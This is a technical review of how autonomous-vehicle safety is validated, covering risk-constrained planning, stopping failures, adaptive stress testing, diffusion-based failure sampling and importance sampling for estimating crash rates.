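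In *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernhard (2022) describes a planner that limits the share of driving time the vehicle spends too close to others. He took the idea from human drivers. One study he cites found that where a lane ends and people have to merge, they violate the safe distance for 4–8% of their driving time. Another classed only about 40% of recorded lane changes as safe. The planner predicts a range of possible behaviour for each driver and prioritises checking the worst cases.

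Bernhard simulated a vehicle entering a freeway and one turning left, with limits from 1% to 100% on the share of time spent too close to other vehicles. The planner had no collisions at limits of 10% or below, but collisions began at 20%. Raising the limit helped the vehicle reach its goal sooner and more often, although the success rate stopped rising once the limit passed 40%. On the freeway entry, the average share of time spent too close matched the limit up to 20%, although single drives sometimes exceeded it. The share did not match the limit for planners that received it only as a penalty in their reward.

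Bernhard attributes the collisions partly to wrong predictions, since a vehicle with a looser margin relies more on prediction. But in the left turn, collisions also occurred at settings of 20% and above when the planner was given the other drivers' exact behaviour, so better prediction would not have removed them all. The safe setting of 10% is close to the human figure, but it comes from only two simulated scenarios. Bernhard also intends the method for dense traffic below 50 km/h, where crashes are less severe, and assumes that drivers accept no violations on highways. The cut-in happens at 90 km/h and breaks the safe distance as soon as the other car enters the lane, so a limit of zero gives the planner no guidance except to restore the distance.

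### Finding out what the other driver will do

At the 10% limit, Bernhard's simulated car moved towards its target lane, then straightened up just before the line, though nobody had programmed it to do so. He compares this to the way human drivers show that they want to change lanes.

The ego vehicle can use a small movement to find out whether another driver will let it in. Suppose that 70% of drivers would let it in, and that merging in front of one who would not causes a crash once in 100 times. Merging immediately then carries a 0.3% risk of a crash. Suppose also that, if the ego vehicle first signals and drifts towards the line, 90% of willing drivers ease off within a second, as do 10% of unwilling drivers for some unrelated reason. If the driver behind eases off, the probability that the driver is willing rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or 95%, and the risk of a crash from merging falls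 to about 0.05%. If the driver does not ease off, the probability of willingness falls to 21%, and the ego vehicle can stay in its lane.

The gap and the speeds have hardly changed, yet the merge is now more than six times safer. The vehicle's belief about the other driver is therefore part of the state, and a tester who records only positions and speeds would give the same score to the moments before and after that belief changed. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh et al., 2016) is devoted to this idea. According to Zheng and colleagues, some contingency planners now automatically weigh the value of such information against the drawbacks of getting it.

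An autonomous vehicle can create danger by drifting towards the lane line to test how another driver will react. The drift may startle the driver into braking hard or swerving, and a driver who dislikes being cut off may speed up. Such a test makes the state less critical only if the vehicle can still abandon the manoeuvre after any likely reaction.

### When stopping creates the danger

Most of these methods rely on stopping when nothing else is safe. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines the end point, called a minimal risk condition, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. But other drivers still have to avoid the stopped vehicle. A driver approaching at 25 m/s who takes a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 103 m to stop, so a car stopped just beyond a bend is a critical state for everyone behind it.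 Sudden braking has a similar effect, and Bernhard cites several studies in which automated vehicles were hit from behind disproportionately often, usually in minor crashes.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected 11 incidents from news reports, hearings and official documents:

- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of one neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. The city's transport agency also reported repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and streetcars.
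- In Austin, several vehicles pulled over in severe weather as designed, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In Austin in 2026, a vehicle stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved it by hand.

The cases show that a stopped vehicle can cause harm without being in a collision, but not how often this happens. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that no central reporting system exists. In several of the 11 cases, the vehicle moved when it should have stayed still. One drove through an emergency scene into downed wires, one drove away from police during a stop, and one dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. A rule that simply discouraged stopping could therefore make matters worse.

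Tandon and colleagues propose that vehicles choose better places to stop, follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters, and get help from remote staff. They also want the vehicle to estimate its confidence in both its reading of a gesture and the authority of the person making it. One gesture-recognition system they cite is right almost 97% of the time and takes about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions, without the smoke or obstructed views common in emergencies. They do not test whether any of these measures would have prevented the incidents.

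Inala and colleagues had already built part of the first proposal into their shield. On a simulated highway, the backup action was to pull over before stopping. At an intersection, it was to drive clear before braking. The vehicle had no collisions in either task, and it never stopped in the intersection, though its trips there were slightly longer.

A vehicle cannot always reach a better place to stop. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) gives the example of a driveshaft that breaks in heavy traffic, where stopping in the lane may be the best any system could do. After Waymo's cars halted in intersections and live lanes during a power cut in San Francisco, Stanford CIS argued for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably have a lower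 automation rating.

Someone also has to decide how a stopped vehicle leaves. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a stop, from software errors to flash ice, and stress that stopping only puts the vehicle in the least risky state available, which may still not be safe. European rules let the vehicle move again once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone, but they barely cover how it should rejoin traffic or what to do if the cause remains. If ice forced the car onto the shoulder, a remote operator has to weigh the chance that another car will slide into it against the danger of driving on the same ice. Kröger and Brettin expect mistakes because the operator may be watching several vehicles and may have had nothing to do for hours.

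## Searching a simulator for failures

Developers learned of many of these stopping failures only after the vehicles had blocked real streets. They would rather find failures in a simulator, but random simulation produces few. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues simulated a simple automated car crossing an intersection with random sensor errors, and it failed about once in 5,000 runs (*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, 2024). A commercial vehicle should fail far less often, so testers use programs that deliberately search for failures.

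*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure.

### A program that chooses the disturbances

An AST simulator contains the ego vehicle's driving software and a model of its surroundings. In an ordinary simulation of the cut-in, random numbers determine how hard the other driver brakes and how large the sensor errors are. In AST, a learning program called the *agent* chooses these disturbances. The agent does not alter the driving software and requires no information about how it works.

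Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, require only three functions from the simulator:

- *Initialize* returns the simulation to its starting state, such as the moment when the other car enters the lane.
- *Step* applies one disturbance and lets the ego vehicle respond. It returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the new state is a failure.
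- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because time has run out.

After each step, the agent receives a reward:

- 0 if the vehicle has failed.
- −α − βd if time has run out without a failure, where α is a large penalty, d is a measure of how far the vehicle was from failing, and β sets the weight of d.
- log p(x | s) otherwise, where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance x in state s.

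Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a crash, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable. Suppose two sequences of three disturbances make the ego vehicle crash in the cut-in. In the first, the other driver brakes hard, with probability 0.01, and keeps braking for two more steps, with probability 0.5 each. The total reward is −5.99, the natural logarithm of 0.0025. In the second, the sensors overestimate the gap three times in a row, with probability 0.1 each time. The total reward is −6.91, the natural logarithm of 0.001. The agent should therefore learn to make the driver brake, even though hard braking is the rarest event in either sequence.

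The penalty has to be large because uneventful runs are highly probable. A run of three disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each has a total of −0.3 before the penalty. If α were 5, this run would score better than either crash and the agent would learn to avoid failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which first applied the method to a self-driving car, set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The distance term matters early in training, when few runs end in a crash. It gives near misses a better score than runs in which nothing came close, so the agent can progress towards a collision.

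### Tree search and neural networks

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible runs. Each node is a state and each branch a disturbance. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the initial state, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward after taking that branch, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the agent has tried the branch, and c is a constant.
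2. On reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Update Q for every branch along the way.

The square root favours branches the agent has seldom tried. After 100 visits to a state, it is 1.07 for a branch tried 4 times and 0.27 for one tried 64 times. A braking force or a sensor error can take any value in a range, so each state could have infinitely many branches. Lee and colleagues add them slowly, and with their settings a state visited 100 times has about 25.

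Some simulators do not expose their state. The aircraft collision avoidance prototype that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with a hidden memory, so they had the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step instead of the disturbance. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier state by replaying the seeds that led to it.

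A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found a near-collision in 18. In one, the collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but the pilot took five seconds to respond. By then the pilot's aircraft had gone from above the other to below it, so the pilot climbed towards it. A sequence like this is more useful to engineers than a failure rate because it suggests what to change.

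Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network that chooses disturbances from the current state. Their simulated car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph, and the disturbances were the pedestrians' movements and sensor errors. In all three scenarios, the network found collisions that were more likely to occur. In two of them, it also used less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. This comparison disfavors tree search because the researchers multiplied the steps in an average search by 100 to represent the repeated runs they thought it needed. In the third scenario, where the crash was easy to find, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps and the network took 800,000.

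The method can also compare two versions of the same software. Lee and colleagues run both versions in parallel with the same seeds, and reward the agent when the new version fails and the old one does not. A developer who changes the driving software every few weeks can use this to check whether an update has introduced a new failure. It would not find a flaw that both versions share.

### Why likelihood belongs in the search

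An agent rewarded only for crashes would find them easily. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. No driving software could prevent that collision, and testers already know it can happen. The log-probability term makes the agent search for a more likely sequence of events that leads to a crash, if one exists.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the simulator. In the three-step example, hard braking led to the more likely crash. If the true probability of hard braking were 0.002 instead of 0.01, the sensor errors would be the more likely cause, and a developer who trusted the original figure would work on the wrong problem. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average and ignore the car, but they acknowledge that real pedestrians' movements may depend on where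 the car is and how attentive they are.

They also replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far a disturbance is from the average, in standard deviations. This substitute can rank a less probable series of disturbances above a more probable one. For a normal distribution, one disturbance five standard deviations from the average lowers the log-probability by 12.5, while ten disturbances of half a standard deviation lower it by a total of only 1.25. The single large disturbance lowers the substitute by 1.8, and the ten small ones lower it by 4.1. An agent trained this way may therefore choose one large disturbance over a series of small ones that is far more probable.

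Even a likely crash may not be preventable. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, the agent made a pedestrian turn and walk into the car, which gave the designer nothing to fix. The third was more useful, because the pedestrian started farther back and barely had to deviate from a normal walk to be hit. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, so Koren and colleagues suggest that it should also watch for people beyond the edge of the road.

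In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found a more extreme case in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. They had the search find 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

They tried two changes to the reward. One counts a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for more than a set share of the run. In a scenario with one pedestrian, the car was not to blame in most collisions found with the original reward. With the new reward, the car had responded improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused it to drive on when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

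A search that counts only crashes for which the ego vehicle is to blame can also miss useful failures. In the cut-in, the other driver is to blame under RSS if an emergency stop on entering the lane causes a crash. The search would discard that crash, even though a vehicle that braked at once would have avoided it.

The other change rewards variety by giving each new failure a bonus that grows with the average distance between its path and the paths in earlier failures. With the same amount of searching, the 25 failures now included four in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car got too close to the first. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

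### Using critical states to guide the search

Du and Driggs-Campbell's simulator had no usable probabilities, so they replaced the log-probability with a score for how dangerous the current state is. At every step, each of the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle could change lanes to the left or right, speed up, brake or carry on, which gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. The likelihood of each combination depends on how the drivers affect one another, and there is no obvious way to measure how far "change lane left" is from average.

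The score combines the distance to the car ahead with the output of a classifier trained on human danger labels. Distance counts for more when the classifier is unsure. To get enough dangerous examples for training, the researchers took states from random simulations and from an earlier search that used distance alone, then balanced the dangerous and safe ones. The classifier's performance levelled off after what they describe as a manageable number of labels.

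A neural network trained to drive fast on a three-lane highway without crashing controlled the vehicle under test. The simulation contained 40 cars, and tree search chose the actions of the eight around that vehicle. Du and Driggs-Campbell compared three rewards for the search: distance alone, the action gap and the human-label score. For each crash, they measured the share of preceding states that were unsafe under RSS.

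The action gap raised that share only slightly over distance alone, as might be expected, since it flags some safe states and misses some doomed ones. The human-label score did better, with the rise from 21% to 32% already described, and it also tended to raise the share in a second starting arrangement of the traffic. RSS judges safety largely by distance, so a search based on distance should have had an advantage on this test. In a typical run guided by human labels, the ego vehicle followed too closely and cut in front of others more often than in typical runs from the other two searches.

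This is good evidence that human labels lead the search to more dangerous driving, but it is little help in estimating how likely that driving is. The reward doesn't account for probability, so the agent isn't penalized for making eight drivers behave strangely at once. The reward also grows with every dangerous step before the crash, so prolonged tailgating scores higher than a sudden failure on an otherwise uneventful drive. A tester worried about a momentary sensor fault would need a different reward. The experiment also covered only one simulator and one fairly simple driving policy, so it is unclear how much labels would help in testing a commercial system.

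### Sampling many failures instead of one

Once an AST agent has learned to cause one kind of crash reliably, it gains little extra reward by looking for another, a problem researchers call *mode collapse*. Rewarding variety helps, but it requires someone to decide what makes two failures different.

Delecki and colleagues instead try to reproduce the whole range of failures, each as often as it would occur relative to the others. If p(x) is the probability of a sequence of disturbances x, they want to draw only sequences that cause a failure, each with probability proportional to p(x). Their method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), uses the kind of neural network that many image generators use. During training, a computer adds random noise to a sequence of disturbances in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise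 into a new sequence.

The difficulty is that training requires failures, which are what the tester lacks. DiFS gets around this by using near-failures, in the following steps:

1. Draw sequences at random from p(x), simulate each one and record how close the vehicle came to failing.
2. Set a threshold that separates the closest runs from the rest. In most of the tests, this was the closest half.
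3. Train the network on the runs within the threshold, labelling each with its distance from failure.
4. Ask the network for sequences with distances between the threshold and an actual failure. Simulate them, since the network may not deliver what it was asked for.
5. Tighten the threshold using the new results, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The distance labels let the network produce runs closer to failure than most of the runs it was trained on. On a simple two-dimensional problem with a failure probability of 3.5 in 100,000, training took about four rounds with the labels and eight without them.

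To check whether the generated failures were representative, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 reference failures for each problem by random simulation. For a simulated lunar lander, that took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured *coverage*, the share of reference failures that were close to at least one generated run.

| | Runs that fail | Coverage of known failures |
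|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander, DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, DiFS | 69% | 98% |

The lander can miss its pad on either side. AST caused a miss in nine out of ten runs, but its runs resembled very few of the known failures. A developer who fixed only what AST found might leave most of the failures unfixed.

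Success rates may be lower in driving. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applied a diffusion model to sensor errors in driving scenarios, and at best 21% of the model's sequences led to a collision. In one scenario, the known failures were so scattered that no main type stood out, so a search for the single most likely failure would be especially misleading there.

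### A commercial truck in a cut-in

Most of these experiments tested simple driving models. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published a test of the planning software that Torc Robotics uses in its self-driving trucks. The truck drove on a simulated highway while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. AST and DiFS could change only the position at which the truck perceived that vehicle. Torc funded the study and three of the researchers work there, but the method did not rely on inside knowledge of the planner.

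With random position errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. A textbook driving model crashed in 40% of random runs, so the truck's planner was harder to make fail than the systems tested in earlier studies. After 1,000 training runs each, AST and DiFS were tested on another 300.

| | Random errors | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share ending in a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
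| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision, without training | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

AST needed much less computation to produce a collision, and the trained agent still caused one in every run when the researchers moved the cut-in 5 m nearer or farther away. But its errors followed one broad pattern, and the failures that DiFS found were more varied and far more probable. The log-probabilities cover each run only up to the collision, so they also depend on how long the run lasted. But unless the AST runs were much longer, a difference of almost 1,400 means that their errors were less likely by a factor hundreds of digits long. The AST collisions were also more severe, with a typical closing speed of about 13 m/s, compared with 11 m/s for DiFS.

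Warner and colleagues used required deceleration to divide the nine DiFS collisions into four unavoidable crashes and five planner failures. Even if that division were sound, nine collisions would be too few to estimate the proportion of each kind. The five planner failures are still the most useful product of the search, because engineers can replay them and see where the planner went wrong.

### How large the sensor errors may be

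Warner and colleagues assumed the errors of the truck's sensors instead of measuring them. The assumed errors are normally distributed and grow with distance, with a standard deviation of 1.3 m along the road for a vehicle 15 m ahead. They treated these as the largest errors that a safety requirement would allow. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement makes smaller errors, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This approach avoids an expensive measurement and makes the result apply to any sensor that meets the requirement.

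The argument works for the size of errors but not for their pattern. In the simulation, the error at each moment is independent of the one before. Averaging 25 independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.3 m leaves an error of about 0.26 m, so a planner that smooths its measurements can handle them. A badly calibrated sensor might instead place every vehicle 1 m too far away. This error is smaller than one standard deviation of the simulated errors, but averaging does not reduce it. The real truck could then be less safe than the simulated one.

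Independence also makes the log-probabilities hard to interpret. A sequence of 100 errors, each half a standard deviation to the left, has a higher probability density than a typical random sequence because every error is small. Yet the chance that 100 independent errors all point left is about 1 in 10³⁰. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS failures as about as likely as ordinary random runs, but that compares single sequences. Such failures can still be rare, and none occurred in 2,000 random runs.

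### Grouping failures into patterns

A list of several hundred failing runs does little to help an engineer decide what to repair, so Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis* to look for patterns that many runs share. The method finds the patterns over time that account for most of the differences between runs, then describes each run by how much of each pattern it contains. If the error always grew steadily before a crash and only its final size varied, a single number would be enough to describe each run.

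They applied this to 300 AST failures, sorted the results into three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an *eigenfailure*. Errors along the road affected the outcome more than sideways errors, and the moments just before the collision mattered most. The eigenfailures caused a collision in every scenario tested when the researchers fed them back into the simulator, including scenarios slightly different from the original.

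This check is stronger than a plausible-looking chart because it shows that the patterns are enough to cause a crash. But the first three components accounted for only 40% of the variation, so the runs differed in many ways that the summary leaves out. The patterns also include quirks of the search. The truck crashed when the errors shifted the other vehicle to the left, but AST first shifted it to the right for no purpose. An engineer who took the whole sequence as a diagnosis might look for a sensor fault that does not exist.

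Warner and colleagues did not analyse the DiFS failures in this way, though they say the method would extend to them. Those failures were more varied and more probable, so their patterns would probably be more informative, but nine collisions are too few to find any. The study also does not establish whether the eigenfailures would make a real truck crash.

### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their 100 aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether no sequence of disturbances would cause one or the search had missed such a sequence. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer likewise warn that AST can settle on a poor solution when a better one exists.

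The truck study shows that results can depend heavily on the search itself. While tuning AST, Warner and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how strongly each result changes the agent. The agent caused a collision in 96% of 300 training runs at their standard setting, but in only 3% at a rate about three times higher and 3% at one six times lower. The truck and the cut-in were the same each time. Against a slightly better planner, a badly tuned agent might have found no failures, and the tester could have mistaken this for evidence of safety.

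By the rule of three, 2,000 random runs without a collision show with 95% confidence that the truck crashes in fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins, if the assumed errors are right. A search that finds no collisions gives no comparable limit, because the agent does not choose disturbances at their natural frequency.

Corso, Moss and colleagues discuss measuring how thoroughly a search has covered the possible disturbances, and stopping when further runs add little coverage. This is practical only for small problems. The intersection test that Delecki and colleagues used has 96 separate sensor errors per run, so trying just a high and a low value for each would take 2⁹⁶ runs, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Coverage may also stop growing while there is still more to find, because the agent keeps returning to the same region.

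Finding a failure does not show how often the vehicle fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) treats that as a separate problem, since a search that converges on one failure leaves the others unexplored. Even if adaptive stress testing (AST) has found the most likely failure, the combined probability of the others may be much greater. A thousand other failures, each a tenth as likely, would together occur a hundred times as often as the most likely one.

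## Estimating how often the vehicle will crash

Random simulation can estimate the crash rate because every event happens at its assumed natural frequency. However, Warner and colleagues saw no crash in 2,000 random runs of their truck. With *importance sampling*, the tester makes dangerous events happen more often than their natural frequency, then corrects for this by counting each crash as a fraction of one.

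### Weighting the crashes

Write τ for a complete run of the simulator and p(τ) for its natural probability. Let I(τ) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is

μ = Σ p(τ) I(τ),

summed over all possible runs. Now let q(τ) be the probability of the same run in a simulator that the tester has altered. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(τ) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ) / q(τ)] × I(τ).

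The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered simulator, with each crash counted p(τ)/q(τ) times. This ratio is the *weight* of the run. To estimate μ, the tester adds the weights of the runs that end in a crash and divides by the total number of runs.

Suppose the driver in the cut-in makes an emergency stop once in 10,000 times, and half of these stops end in a crash. The probability of such a crash is 0.00005, so random simulation produces about one in 20,000 runs. If the tester makes the driver stop in half of all runs, each run with a stop has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs would then give about 250 crashes, and the estimated crash probability would be 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, the same as before.

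The average is correct as long as the altered simulator can produce every run that could naturally end in a crash. If it never made the driver stop, for example, the average would leave out crashes that involve a stop, and no weighting could restore them.

In a run with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios for each step. The tester doesn't need to know how the driving software works, because its behaviour contributes the same factor to p and q, and that factor cancels. But the product of many ratios can be extreme. If each of 100 steps has a ratio of 1.1, the run counts as nearly 14,000 runs. A few such runs can dominate the estimate, so the tester has to choose the alterations carefully.

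### The ideal sampler

The best possible altered simulator would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Then q(τ) = p(τ)/μ for every crash, so every weight would equal μ and a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for q contains μ, the number the tester wants to know. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) therefore calls the result "somewhat useless" as it stands and looks for approximations. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* tries to reproduce the same ideal distribution.

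The failure probability v(s) of each state makes it possible to build the ideal sampler one step at a time. In state s, the sampler should choose the disturbance x, which leads to state s′, with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s).

The sampler draws each next event x with probability q(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′)/v(s), where p(x | s) is the event's natural probability in state s, s′ is the state it leads to, and v is the failure probability of a state. These probabilities add up to 1 because v(s) is by definition the sum of p(x | s) v(s′) over all next events. The ratio p/q for each step is therefore v(s)/v(s′). When these ratios are multiplied along a run that crashes, the intermediate terms cancel and the final state has v = 1, so the product is v(s₀), the failure probability of the starting state s₀.

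In the chain of clear, close and imminent states, the failure probabilities were 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.5. The ideal sampler works as follows:

| Step | Natural probability | Ideal probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to close | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.05 / 0.0005 = 1 | 0.01 |
| Close to imminent | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 1 | 0.1 |
| Imminent to crash | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |

Every run crashes, and every run has a weight of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, the true answer.

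The chain has only one route to a crash. Suppose instead that the driver in the cut-in brakes moderately with probability 0.1 or hard with probability 0.01, and that the probability of failure is then 0.01 after moderate braking and 0.2 after hard braking. The probability of failing through moderate braking is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and through hard braking it is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The ideal sampler therefore chooses hard braking twice as often as moderate braking, although moderate braking is naturally ten times as common.

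A tester who knew v exactly would not need to sample, but even rough values greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Path-ZVA* (2018), a method for highly reliable systems, uses approximate values of v in this kind of formula. In the chain, a tester who knew only which steps lead toward a crash might give each of them a probability of one half. An eighth of the runs would then crash, each with a weight of 0.004, and the tester would need about 1/290 as many runs as random simulation to reach the same precision.

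For a commercial vehicle, nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use a model of a human driver instead. For each manoeuvre a nearby car could make, they multiply its natural probability by the chance that a human-driven ego vehicle would crash afterwards. They add up these products for each car and alter the behaviour of only the car with the highest total. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had also used this scheme. If the vehicle under test brakes later than the human model, some states are more dangerous than the products indicate. The weighted estimate of the crash rate is still correct on average, but it may take many more runs to become accurate.

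### Learning where to look

A tester can train the sampler on the vehicle itself instead of borrowing failure probabilities from another driver. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the vehicle's surroundings as an adversary that gradually learns the ideal sampler. Like diffusion-based failure sampling, this approach must train on some failures before it can find many.

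In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer likewise let near-failures count a little. A neural network takes the current state and gives the mean and spread of the next disturbance. Training repeats three steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with the present network.
2. Compare each new run with one from a stored set. Replace the stored run with a probability that depends on which is naturally more likely, which came closer to failing, and how readily the network produces each.
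3. Adjust the network so that it produces runs like those in the stored set.

The weighted estimate uses every run the method simulates. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested the method on four systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, and gave each method they compared 50,000 runs per trial. For a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the estimate was off by 9% on average. Random simulation was off by 28%, and an older method that ignores the state was off by 22%.

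A learned sampler that overlooks one kind of failure makes the vehicle look safer than it is. In one test, a pendulum could fall to either side, but the older method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, about what missing half the failures would produce. On an aircraft collision avoidance system, a policy-gradient method from Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, gave estimates that were 91% too low. Random simulation gave scattered estimates, but they were not consistently too low.

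### Dense reinforcement learning

These test problems had at most two other moving objects. Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate crash rates in ordinary traffic, with many cars making decisions ten times a second. They built a traffic model from driving records collected in Michigan. At each step, it gives every background car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: left and right lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration. A neural network is then meant to learn when one of these cars should misbehave.

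Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because almost nothing in the training data was relevant to crashes. Most of the time, the cars are so far apart that no manoeuvre makes a difference. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if the expected outcome is the same whatever the background cars do next. The action gap of Huang and colleagues is based on nearly the same idea, but it concerns the actions of the ego vehicle instead of those of the other drivers. In practice, Feng and colleagues identify critical states with a measure that deliberately overestimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second.

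Their method, *dense reinforcement learning*, deletes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins the remaining ones. If a car cuts in and nothing critical happens for the next 2.8 seconds, the cut-in and the next critical moment become consecutive steps in training. The result of a crash then reaches the manoeuvres that led to it without passing through dozens of uncritical steps.

Feng and colleagues prove that the deletion does not change the average direction in which training adjusts the network. It also makes each adjustment less noisy. Under an assumption they expect to hold early in training, keeping 0.7% of steps reduces the variance by about 99.3%.

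The method was first tested on a pure search for crashes, in which the network controlled the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle on a three-lane highway. The measure marked 99.3% of steps as uncritical, and 80.5% of episodes contained no critical step. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause more crashes. In one crash, three cars together boxed in the ego vehicle. The same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

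### Training a sampler instead of an attacker

A search of this kind gives no crash rate, so to estimate one, Feng and colleagues had the network set only the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes its most dangerous manoeuvre. The measure selects both the car and the manoeuvre. If the selected car does something else, it drives naturally, as all the other cars do. In a two-lane test, 99.78% of steps needed no intervention. The ratios for those steps are exactly 1, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

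The reward is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with a crash, it is minus the product of two weights, one for the sampler being trained and one for the sampler that generated the run. A higher average reward means a lower variance in the final estimate, so the network learns to make crashes frequent and their weights small.

Since the reward is never positive, the network can also improve its score by no longer producing crashes with large weights. This happened when the network generated its own training data. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues therefore generated the data with a fixed sampler that triggers the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time in critical states, so that the network could not affect which crashes it was trained on.

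### From 190 million tests to 91,000

The main experiment simulated drives of 400 m on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, the vehicle had a 1.58 in 10 million chance of crashing on each drive. Feng and colleagues asked how many drives it takes to estimate this rate to within 30%.

For n tests with crash probability p, the confidence interval extends about z√(p/n) to each side of the estimate, where z depends on the confidence level. Dividing by p gives the relative half-width r, and solving for n gives

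n = z² / (r²p).

At 90% confidence, z is 1.645, and z²/r² with r = 0.3 is 30.1. The tester therefore needs to see about 30 crashes, which takes 30.1 / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷), or 190 million tests. This matches the published number. At the more usual 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the tester would need 270 million tests.

In the altered traffic, the same precision took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer than in natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, at 3.2 per 1,000 tests. The number of tests fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights, so the estimate needed about 290 crashes instead of the 30 needed in natural traffic. If every crash had counted the same, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

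| Simulated road | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Two lanes, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

The test counts don't include training the sampler, which ran on 500 processor cores. A developer who had to retrain it after every software update would lose some of the benefit. Feng and colleagues checked whether retraining was necessary by testing a second driving model in traffic trained against the first. The estimate was still accurate and took about 1,000 times fewer tests than natural traffic. This is encouraging for small updates, but a test with two models on one simulated highway doesn't show how different a vehicle can be before the sampler stops working well.

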